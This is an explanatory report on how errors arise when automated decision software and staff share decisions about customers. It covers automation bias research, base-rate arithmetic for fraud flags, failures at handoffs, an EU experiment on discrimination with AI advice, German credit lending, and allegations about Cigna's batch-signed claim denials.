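# Errors when automated systems and staff decide together about customers

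## How errors arise when software and staff share a decision about a customer

Banks, insurers, shops, airlines and public agencies use software to help decide how to treat their customers. A program may score a loan application, stop a payment, compare a shopper's face with a watchlist or answer a question about a refund. Staff are usually involved too. Some make the decision themselves with the software's advice, some approve its output, and some see a case only if the customer objects. Managers and regulators tend to count on staff to correct the software's mistakes. Researchers who study automation have found that staff often don't, partly because people rely too much on automated outputs, and partly because information is lost and responsibility becomes unclear when a case is handed over.

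### One refused payment

In an invented example, a bank customer uses a new phone to try to send 1,800 euros to a builder she has never paid before. The bank's software scores every payment for signs of fraud, and this one exceeds the threshold because the sum is large and both the payee and the device are new. The software refuses the payment and adds a flag to a queue. The customer is honest, so she is a false positive, meaning a customer the software should not have flagged.

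An hour later a reviewer opens the case. Reviewers are staff who check automated outputs before or after they take effect. The screen shows the score and the three reasons for it. The account history, one click away, shows that the customer registered the phone at her branch last week and has since paid a surveyor. The reviewer confirms the refusal without checking the history. Releasing the payment would have been an override, a decision that departs from the automated output. Confirming the refusal is an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong automated output. If the reviewer stopped at the score because a high score seemed to settle the matter, the likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants.

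That same morning, a thief empties another customer's account in small sums, each scoring below the threshold. The software raises no alert, so staff don't check the account. This is an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the software didn't alert them.

The builder's customer rings the bank. The agent can see that the payment failed but not why, and cannot release it, so he opens a ticket for the fraud team. This is a handoff, in which a case passes between software and people or between organisations, along with its information and the duty to act on it. The ticket leaves out what she told him about the phone. A second reviewer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the refusal and closes the ticket. When she complains formally, a complaints officer looks for the audit trail, the stored record from which someone can later reconstruct a decision, and finds a score,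 a time and a click. The officer cannot tell whether the first reviewer weighed the account history and rejected it or never opened it.

The click may be an example of nominal review, which exists on paper but cannot change, or almost never changes, the outcome. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), discussing people who supervise programs that write code, argues that somebody who understands nothing about the output can pass a check that asks only for approval or rejection. It proposes that every consequential choice be recorded with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. "Refused because the device is not registered to the customer" would have been such a record, and the complaints officer could have tested it in a minute and found it false. Lumbroso supports the proposal with argument and with illustrations largely from his own projects, so it remains open how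 much such records would improve decisions in a busy fraud team, though they would at least let somebody find the mistake.

### Four ways of dividing the work

What a reviewer can catch depends on which cases he or she sees, and when. Four arrangements cover most dealings with customers.

- Software advises and a person decides. A loan officer reads a recommended refusal beside the application and sends the answer under her own name. She sees every case, so in principle she can correct wrong refusals and wrong approvals alike.
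- Software decides and a person approves. The outcome is ready, and takes effect once a member of staff signs. Agreement costs one click, while disagreement may call for a written reason and a second opinion. Nominal review grows easily under these conditions.
- Software decides and a person hears complaints. The outcome takes effect at once and staff see only the cases whose customers object. Somebody who gives up, or who never learns that software refused her, does not reach a reviewer. Nor do mistakes in the customer's favour, since few people complain about those.
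- Software talks to the customer and passes hard cases on. A chat program answers most questions and transfers the remainder. Staff depend on the software to recognise a hard case, and one that it treats as easy stays where it is.

Many organisations combine these arrangements. The bank in the example refuses first, reviews afterwards and then hears complaints. Advice and decisions are also harder to separate than the list suggests, because a loan officer who follows every recommendation has in effect handed the decision to the software. Legal duties can depend on whether the officer or the software makes the decision.

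Staff also have different jobs under different arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, people take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. A chat program that passes cases on needs at least a working handover. Approval and complaint desks depend on error detection. An employer who pairs a skilled loan officer with a scoring program is presumably hoping for synergy.

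Gaube and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. The agent who took the customer's call had some of that understanding but no control. Their paper presents a framework based on earlier research and reports no measurements of its own, but the condition is useful for testing any claim that "a human checks every case".

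### Automation bias and its neighbours

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which in severe cases persists even when users have contradictory evidence in front of them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes such evidence part of the definition, so an operator who wrongly follows the system with no contradictory evidence within reach has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. By that definition, missing the thief's small payments was an error of omission without automation bias, at least if the bank gave nobody the job of checking payments that the software had let through.

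Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of the bias from a strong one. A reviewer who confirms the refusal without opening the account history shows the weak form, which they associate with negligence. A reviewer who opens the history, sees the registered phone and still confirms the refusal shows the strong form, which they describe as deference to the software as a higher authority. Moving the account history onto the first screen might help the careless reviewer but would do little for the deferential one, and a log that records only the final click does not show which kind of reviewer made the error.

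Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. It usually refers to slack monitoring, when people stop watching a system after it has worked well for months. Automation bias, as this report uses the term, concerns the weight people give to a system's output. The two overlap a good deal, and researchers disagree about whether to separate them. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that some authors distinguish them by their causes, while others see a shared mechanism of attention and judgement. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against blaming complacency too quickly. They studied explanations for why people using computerised alerting tools fail to react, and argue that what looks like laziness may come from complicated decisions under uncertainty, which vary with the case, the operator's skill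 and the design of the tool.

Fatigue and overload are harder to distinguish from automation bias. A tired reviewer would misread a paper file too, so a fair test is whether the same mistakes happen without the software. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. Romeo and Conti, summarising earlier reviews, list cognitive overload among the strongest causes of the bias, because an overloaded person cannot check. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it also affects who is held responsible. A reviewer who has time to check and doesn't has made a poor judgement, while one who has only ninety seconds a case is working under a staffing decision that someone else made.

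Staff can also make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People who have watched a system make mistakes discount its advice even where it outperforms them. A reviewer who has released forty honest customers in a row may start to release everyone, including thieves. In both errors, people's trust doesn't match the system's actual accuracy, and one team can make both in the same week.

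Whole organisations can also over-rely on software. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office scandal as a notable case, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Users accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls it a gross failure of management, so explanations that consider only the psychology of individual users seem incomplete.

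### Control rooms and cockpits

The early work concerned industrial plants and aircraft, but much of it could still describe a back office. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what remains for people to do once engineers have automated a process. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, and leaves the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to watching, citing vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She observed that requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers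 without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's more serious objection was to the logic of installing a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asking the operator to check its decisions. If the computer takes more factors into account, and faster, the operator cannot check its work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The objection is weaker for a refused payment, where the reviewer may have a fact missing from the software's data, such as the customer's visit to her branch, but it applies fully where the reviewer sees only the data the software used.

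Experiments on automation bias followed in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates worked one at a time at a screen. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this half that the aid might miss events or give faulty directions, and that the gauges and map were always right.

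The eight trials contained 100 events. On six of them the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On six other events the aid gave a direction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students who had it obeyed 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one of them never obeyed a wrong direction; 23% obeyed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of the published paper, carries the same three rates. (In one passage Skitka gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the silent events, but her own average implies 59%.)

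Overall, students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the aid would stop improving the overall result once it failed on roughly one event in five. An organisation that reports only the overall gain can therefore report it accurately while its software and staff together produce a kind of error that hardly existed before.

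The students obeyed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time when it gave a direction, but the true figure was 94%. This fits poorly with the idea that people obey machines because they think them infallible. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today lists Skitka's possible explanations, which are that people choose the easiest option, make less effort when they share a task, feel less responsible for it, and treat the computer as an authority. The experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

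In another experiment in the same report, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as students who flew alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction made no difference either, though teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce errors of commission. A bank that adds a second signature to a refusal should probably not assume that this doubles the scrutiny.

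Trained pilots in a simulator did no better than students in a laboratory. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, though they wrote afterwards that the alert alone would not justify doing so. In an earlier simulator study, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

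These results should be applied to decisions about customers with care. The students had gauges that were always right, but a bank reviewer has no such reliable source, because the account history may be incomplete and the customer may be lying. Some deference to the software is therefore reasonable, and it is harder to tell afterwards which decisions to accept its output were biased.

Recent work broadly confirms the pattern but points to more causes. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 peer-reviewed experimental and quantitative studies of people working with artificial intelligence, dating from January 2015 to April 2025 and involving 19,774 participants in total. They find that excessive trust and limited attention still matter, but so do professional expertise, knowledge of how AI works, and the effort needed to check its output. Explanations of an output often fail to improve accuracy, and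 those that are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. Experience gives only partial protection. In a 2023 study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. Their review is good evidence about what makes the bias worse or better, but much weaker evidence about how often it occurs in ordinary offices.

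### Ten thousand payments

Bias explains only some wrong refusals. Others follow from arithmetic, before any reviewer has opened a case. Suppose 500 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, is then 5%. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of the frauds and 4% of the honest payments, and refuses every payment it flags.

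Suppose the software screens 10,000 payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. It flags 450 of the frauds and misses 50. It also flags 4% of the 9,500 honest payments, which is 380. The queue therefore holds 830 flags, of which 380, or 46%, are wrong. A manager who has heard that the software "catches 90% of fraud and bothers only 4% of honest customers" may be surprised that so many flags are wrong.

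If a reviewer who never releases a real fraud corrects 60% of the wrong flags, 228 honest customers get their payments through and 152 stay refused. If automation bias or haste lowers that rate to 10%, only 38 get through and 342 stay refused. The 50 missed frauds go through in both cases because they never enter the review queue. A reviewer who distrusted the software completely and released every flagged payment would leave no honest customer refused but would let 450 more frauds through.

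The base rate changes the picture sharply. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of frauds that the software flags and *f* the share of honest payments that it flags. The wrong share of all flags is then

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*].

With *s* at 90% and *f* at 4% throughout, rarer fraud gives the following results per 10,000 payments.

| Base rate | Flags | Wrong flags | Wrong share of flags | Frauds not flagged | Honest customers still refused, 60% corrected | Honest customers still refused, 10% corrected | Review time at ten minutes a case |
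|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 830 | 380 | 46% | 50 | 152 | 342 | 138 hours |
| 1% | 486 | 396 | 81% | 10 | 158 | 356 | 81 hours |
| 0.1% | 409 | 400 | 98% | 1 | 160 | 360 | 68 hours |

As fraud becomes rarer, the number of honest customers flagged hardly changes, but the number of real frauds flagged falls close to zero. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would find about one real fraud in every 45 flags. The same software that performs well on test data containing plenty of fraud can therefore produce mostly false positives in a branch or a month where fraud is rare.

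Time is the other constraint. At ten minutes a case, 830 flags take 138 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's full-time work. Suppose the bank allows 40 hours. Staff could spend just under three minutes on each flag, but if that haste cut the correction rate from 60% to 10%, 342 honest customers would stay refused. Or they could keep to ten minutes, review 240 flags picked at random and leave 590 refusals unchecked. That would free about 66 honest customers and leave 314 refused. The full 138 hours would have left only 152 refused. The correction rates here are assumptions, and how steeply accuracy falls as time is cut would vary by task. But anybody who knows the number of flags and the number of staff can work out the hours before a system goes live.

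A low override rate does not by itself prove that staff are reviewing flags in name only. The careful reviewer above overrides 27% of flags and the hasty one under 5%, so in that case the low rate does reflect a problem. But if the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest payments, roughly ten of about 460 flags would be wrong, and a perfect reviewer would override about 2%. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong, for instance from a sample of cases that other staff decide without seeing its output.

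### How a handoff fails

A correct judgement helps the customer only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. A handoff can fail in four ways, and several of these failures may occur one after another in the same case.

Some errors arise because nobody passes the case on. The 50 missed frauds are examples, as is a chat program that keeps giving standard answers to a customer with an unusual problem. This error can be harder to see when two organisations are involved, because each may believe the other is responsible for acting. Neither one's records show a refusal, because nobody has refused to help.

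Context is lost when software hands a case to staff. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system can act only on minimum information. Complaint handlers often start in the same position, with an outcome and perhaps a code, while the reasons stay in the scoring system and the customer's explanation stays in a call recording. Each new person asks the customer to begin again and works from a slightly different version of the case.

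An error can go uncorrected when the staff member who receives the case has no authority to fix it. For example, a telephone agent may believe a customer but be unable to release her payment. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Such an arrangement looks well staffed from outside because a polite person answers the telephone, but the outcome is the same as if nobody had answered. Authority can also be too burdensome to use, as when a reviewer must justify every override of the software to a supervisor but can accept its decisions without explanation.

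Errors can persist when the person who receives a case lacks the skill or, probably more often, the time to deal with it. Bainbridge pointed out that people who only monitor lose the ability to take over, and the supervisor they call for help may have lost it too. Time can run short at the complaints desk. If half of the honest customers who are still refused after review complain, and each complaint takes twenty minutes, the careful reviewer's 152 wrongful refusals produce about 25 hours of work for the desk and the hasty reviewer's 342 produce 57. A desk with staff for 25 hours will then have a backlog of about 96 justified complaints.

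## The European Commission's experiment with loan and hiring professionals

In the invented example of the refused payment, the reviewer could go wrong by trusting the fraud score too much or too little, but the customer's identity did not affect the decision. Real reviewers may prefer some customers to others, sometimes without knowing it, and an override can then add an error instead of removing one. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, examined this with 1,411 professionals who chose whom to hire or lend to.

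*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the study. The researchers had published the main results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They wanted to know whether people stop a discriminatory system from discriminating, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes they can, and whether a system that ignores gender and nationality stops people from discriminating.

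### Applicants, models and professionals

The researchers used real applicants because professionals who know that a case is invented may not care how they decide it. In February 2023 they recruited 528 adults from the general public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, and gave everyone two tasks. In the first, which represented a job, applicants had five minutes to add up sets of four single-digit numbers. They got 61 sums right on average, with a range from 18 to 120. In the second, which represented a loan, an applicant who received 100 points, worth €4.30, would invest them, get back 300 and choose how much to repay the lender. Applicants chose to repay 108 points on average. They also gave their age, education, income and nationality, and answered questions about the adding task. The researchers used the answers about the task to calculate an "interview score" for motivation and self-confidence.

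The researchers used these data to train four random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Two were for hiring and two for lending. Each predicted whether an applicant would be in the top 30% at the task. In each pair, the "fair" model used age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The team had first tried a standard toolkit that reweights the training data, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they left both out of the fair models. "Fair" therefore means only that a model did not use gender or nationality. Such a model can still treat men and women differently if their incomes differ, because it uses income.

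Leaving out the two characteristics lowered measured accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and from 91% to 85% in hiring. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that predicted "no" for everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

In the summer of 2023 the polling company Ipsos ran the second stage with 705 banking and 706 human resources professionals from the same two countries. About a third of those who started the survey failed questions about the rules and could not continue, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for what the others did. Of the professionals who remained, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one.

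### What the professionals saw

Before choosing, each professional rated the importance of six characteristics (gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score) and named the type of applicant they preferred on each. They then saw their answers in a table. Professionals with a model next saw its preferences in the same format, with an explicit explanation. The generic group read that their model took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while the fair group read that relying on their model ensured they did not discriminate. Both groups learned that they could disregard the grades, and both answered a question checking whether they understood if the system discriminated.

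The professionals then chose between two applicants in each of twelve pairs. The applicants appeared side by side, with a grade from double minus to double plus beside each characteristic and an overall grade at the bottom. The grades for single characteristics came from a technique called LIME, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction. The group without AI saw the characteristics but no grades. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality but not both, and their overall grades were at most two steps apart.

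Participants earned a bonus that depended on how a chosen applicant had actually performed. Hiring professionals received four points for each correct sum, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. Lenders received whatever the borrower had decided to repay. The bonus averaged €6.00 for hiring and €4.40 for lending, on top of the standard participation fee.

### Prejudice without any software

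The choices of the 460 professionals who had no AI show what human judgement contributed by itself. The analysis estimates how each difference between two applicants changed the chance that a professional picked the first one. Leaving aside the terms for the other characteristics, the estimated chance was

0.50 + 0.042*W* − 0.028*N* − 0.035*F*.

*W* is 1 when the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 when they have the same gender. Similarly, *N* is 1 when the first applicant is Italian and the second German, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 when they have the same nationality. *F* is 1 when the first applicant is foreign to the professional and the second is a compatriot, and −1 in the reverse case.

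A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. An Italian paired with a similar German had about a 44% chance of being chosen by a German professional and 51% by an Italian one. The preference for compatriots is statistically clear, but the separate disadvantage for Italians could be due to chance.

Professionals of both sexes favoured women, although 51% of the whole sample had said they preferred men. The preference for compatriots also remained after Gaudeul and colleagues allowed for people's stated preferences, and they infer that part of the bias was unconscious. The biases were small and the decisions very noisy, with the characteristics on the screen explaining only about 3% of the variation in choices. The people chosen performed no better than applicants picked at random would have.

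### How the advice changed the choices

An applicant whose overall grade was two steps better than the rival's won only about 55% of the time. The rate would have been 100% if the professionals had always followed the grades, and 50% if they had chosen at random. It was about the same for the fair and discriminatory models, although the team had predicted in its preregistration that people would follow the fair one more. Grades still had some effect, because applicants with better grades won more often than their visible characteristics alone would predict.

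Professionals who had read that their model could lead them to discriminate rated it as fair as the other group rated theirs. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than others to follow it. A bank will apparently learn little by asking its loan officers how much they depend on a score.

The figure of 55% also explains an apparent contradiction between the published accounts. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a March news article from the unit behind the study, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the model was fair. The first describes how often overseers followed the advice overall, while the second compares the fair and unfair models. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on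 Discriminatory Outcomes*, a 2024 conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports both findings, stating that people followed the advice in 55% of cases, irrespective of its bias.

Advice with so little pull could still change who was chosen, because the professionals' own tilts were about as small.

| | Women and men | Italians and Germans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Women favoured, about 54 to 46 | German professionals favoured Germans, about 56 to 44; Italians close to even |
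| Fair model | No clear preference | German professionals still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Shift towards men, enough to disadvantage women according to the conference paper | Larger disadvantage for Italians |

The sizes in the first row come from the published coefficients. Gaudeul and colleagues show the effects with AI only in charts, without the estimates, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. Their accounts of the generic model also differ. In the paper, they say that a bias against men turned into one against women, but in a passage of the longer report they say only that discrimination against men fell with either model, and describe the reversal among male professionals. The grades for single characteristics also suggest caution. Gender grades barely moved choices towards men, whereas nationality grades moved them towards Germans, even though the generic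 models gave gender far more weight.

The fair model reduced the gender bias but did not change the nationality bias, a difference Gaudeul and colleagues attribute to the professionals' initial preferences. Unaided professionals favoured women, and a model that ignored gender weakened that preference. The sample as a whole showed no significant preference for Italians, so a model that ignored nationality had no comparable bias to offset.

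This explains the average better than it explains the German professionals, who did disfavour Italians when they worked alone and continued to with the fair model. Perhaps their preference was harder to shift. Professionals had rated nationality as more important than gender, and their stated preferences matched their own nationality much more closely (a correlation of 0.77) than their own gender (0.34). A model whose output doesn't mention nationality also gives them no reason not to choose a compatriot. The experiment did not test either explanation.

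### Did people follow only the advice they liked?

Some research on public officials suggests that people accept an automated recommendation when it agrees with what they already think and discount it otherwise. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results similarly, concluding that professionals overrode the fair model to favour their preferred candidates and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. They regard this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

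The evidence for selective following is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Someone who prefers men will pick a recommended man more often than someone who prefers women, but would have done so without the recommendation. If people gave extra weight to advice they agreed with, their preferences would affect their choices differently when they received advice. The researchers found that stated preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups. The effects of prejudice and advice seem to have added up, without either strengthening the other.

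The report's breakdown by nationality is inconclusive because the generic model shifted Italian professionals more according to one passage but influenced Germans more according to a later one.

The same comparison bears on a worry the economist T. A. Khan raised in 2023, that a fair model can give a prejudiced person better information and so let them discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer will hire the woman only if she is better by at least 2. With a perfectly accurate and fair prediction, the employer sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer may misjudge them as 8 and 5, see a gap of 3 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, which Gaudeul and colleagues consider reassuring. The result is only mildly reassuring, because people who make little use of a prediction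 cannot use it to discriminate more precisely.

### What the professionals said

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, most of them Italian. Seven of the 13, all Italian, also took part in group workshops. Participants were generally happy to use AI to analyse data, less happy to use it to guide a decision, and least happy to use it to judge softer qualities, such as how somebody came across in an interview. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than a model could.

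They also distinguished their own prejudices from those of their employer and of society. When these conflicted, they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with this attitude is unlikely to object to a discriminatory recommendation that suits the employer's aims. The interviews cannot show that company loyalty drove the choices in the experiment, where no employer was involved and people earned money for themselves. But they suggest that a real workplace could make reviewers less independent than the volunteers were.

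Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right. The second complaint may matter more, because a loan officer who never learns what happened to the applicants cannot tell whether her overrides help. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides and monitor the final decisions for bias, since testing the model alone would miss any bias its users add.

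### How far the findings reach

The professionals had no information that the model lacked. The researchers arranged this deliberately, and it makes the comparison clean, but it removes the best reason for having a reviewer. The professionals could not open an account history, as was possible for the refused payment, or discover that the software had the wrong income for an applicant or had confused two people with the same name.

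The experiment therefore shows something about discrimination but very little about factual errors. The professionals saw nothing on the screen that could contradict a grade, unlike participants in Skitka's flight task, whose gauges contradicted the aid. The generic model's recommendations were also more profitable on average, so rejecting it for using gender was a judgement about fairness that might cost the professional money. Studies that give reviewers independent information, and a field experiment on loan evaluation, come closer to testing whether people catch factual errors.

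That cost was small, as the average results show. The last column converts the difference between the chosen and the recommended applicants into euros.

| Group | Applicants chosen | Applicants the model recommended | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic model | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 | €0.43 |
| Lending, fair model | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 | €0.33 |
| Hiring, generic model | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 | €0.84 |
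| Hiring, fair model | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 | €0.22 |

A payment of 22 cents gave participants little reason to study twelve pairs of strangers closely. A bank employee who approves a bad loan, or a recruiter who must explain a poor appointment, has much more at stake. The experiment doesn't show whether these higher stakes would lead staff to rely on the software more heavily or check it more carefully.

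The small gains in the table may still be too large. The researchers checked the models by cross-validation, training them repeatedly on four fifths of the applicants and testing them on the rest, but kept no separate set of people for a final test. The professionals then chose among the same applicants whose results had gone into the models. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that the models might do worse with new people. This weakens the claim that the professionals would have earned more by following the models' recommendations, but hardly affects the finding that they followed both kinds of model equally.

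Choosing between two people is also unlike most lending. A loan officer normally has one application and can refuse it, approve it, reduce the sum or ask for another document. In the experiment, somebody always got the money. Because the researchers paired applicants with similar grades, participants never saw a case in which the model rated one applicant excellent and the other very poor, and they might have followed it more often there. Overriding the model took no more effort than agreeing with it, and there was no supervisor and no form to fill in. The results therefore apply best where software advises and a person decides, and they may overstate how often staff would change an outcome the software has already prepared.

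The main result is more worrying because these professionals knew whether their model used gender and nationality, and the generic group had read a warning. Most bank staff would not be told this. If a warning did not make people more reluctant to follow a discriminatory model, staff who are unaware of the problem are unlikely to be more reluctant.

### Lending decisions in German banks

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) summarises interview-based research by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society on how German banks decide on loans in practice. A credit bureau supplies a score, which the bank's own system combines with other data to produce a traffic-light rating. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who reviews the file and decides. The systems in common use mostly apply fixed if-then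 rules, whereas the Joint Research Centre's models learned from data.

Bank staff can know things that the rules leave out, such as a temporary fall in income during parental leave or a property that could serve as security. One adviser told the researchers that he had never expected some parents on leave to get a mortgage until a caseworker told him to process their application manually. The professionals in the experiment could not have made this kind of correction.

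Staff also have less authority than the participants in the experiment had. Front-desk staff meet the customer and can see the score but generally cannot change a clear result, and analysts mainly receive the yellow cases. A wrong red light may therefore never reach anyone who can correct it unless an employee asks for an exception. HIIG also reports that some employees did not know whether their system used AI or fixed rules, and that poor technical understanding can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

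HIIG did not measure how often analysts were right or whether they treated groups of customers differently, though it names staff prejudice as one thing that can distort decisions. Prejudice would have the most influence in the yellow cases, because the rules give no clear answer and the analyst decides. In these cases, the analyst is also most likely to have useful information that the software lacks. If a bank removed analysts' discretion in order to prevent discrimination, it could no longer use that discretion to approve the parents' mortgage.

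## Cigna and UnitedHealth: doctors who sign off denials proposed by software

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, have the final say when its software proposes refusing to pay a bill, but former employees say that doctors signed refusals in batches without opening a file. People suing UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, allege that staff had to keep to a computer's forecast of how long each patient would need care. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and no court has found the allegations against either to be true.

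### How PxDx produces a denial

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". A clinic that bills Cigna for a test enters codes for the test and the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test medically necessary, and the software checks the codes against it. If the test and diagnosis match the list, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software sends the claim as a proposed denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

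ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described the next step in March 2023, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna employees. The former employees said that medical directors signed the denials electronically in batches, without seeing patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Two former doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. On this account, Cigna's doctors had the authority to act but no information that the software lacked, the reverse of the telephone agent's position in the invented bank example.

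Cigna adopted PxDx more than a decade ago to cut costs. Ordinarily a nurse screens a doubtful claim, then a medical director reviews it, which can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. For a cheap test, Cigna spent less by paying the bill than by questioning it. PxDx removed most of the cost of refusing such claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. He defended the list, saying it identified care that was unneeded or even harmful and that Cigna had a right to refuse.

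In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid for every such test without looking at the file. In an internal presentation, its officials estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Cigna added the test. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so if the two estimates are comparable, the saving existed only because nobody would review the claims individually.

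Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid seven months after the test.

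### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents ProPublica obtained. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

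The doctors may have reviewed some claims carefully, but an average of 1.2 seconds per claim means they could not have done so for many. If they had spent three minutes on some claims and no time on the others, they could have properly reviewed 2,000 of the 300,000, or one in 150. Spending three minutes on every claim would have taken 15,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 44 doctors.

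Time per case is useful evidence of nominal review because a company can often calculate it from existing records, without knowing which decisions were right. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case cannot have read the patient's medical history, but one who spends ten minutes may read everything and still defer to the software. A quick denial can also be correct. If the only question is whether two codes match, the software has already checked, and the doctor has nothing to add. Review time matters because whether care is "medically necessary" can depend on facts about the patient that the codes leave out, as it did for van Terheyden.

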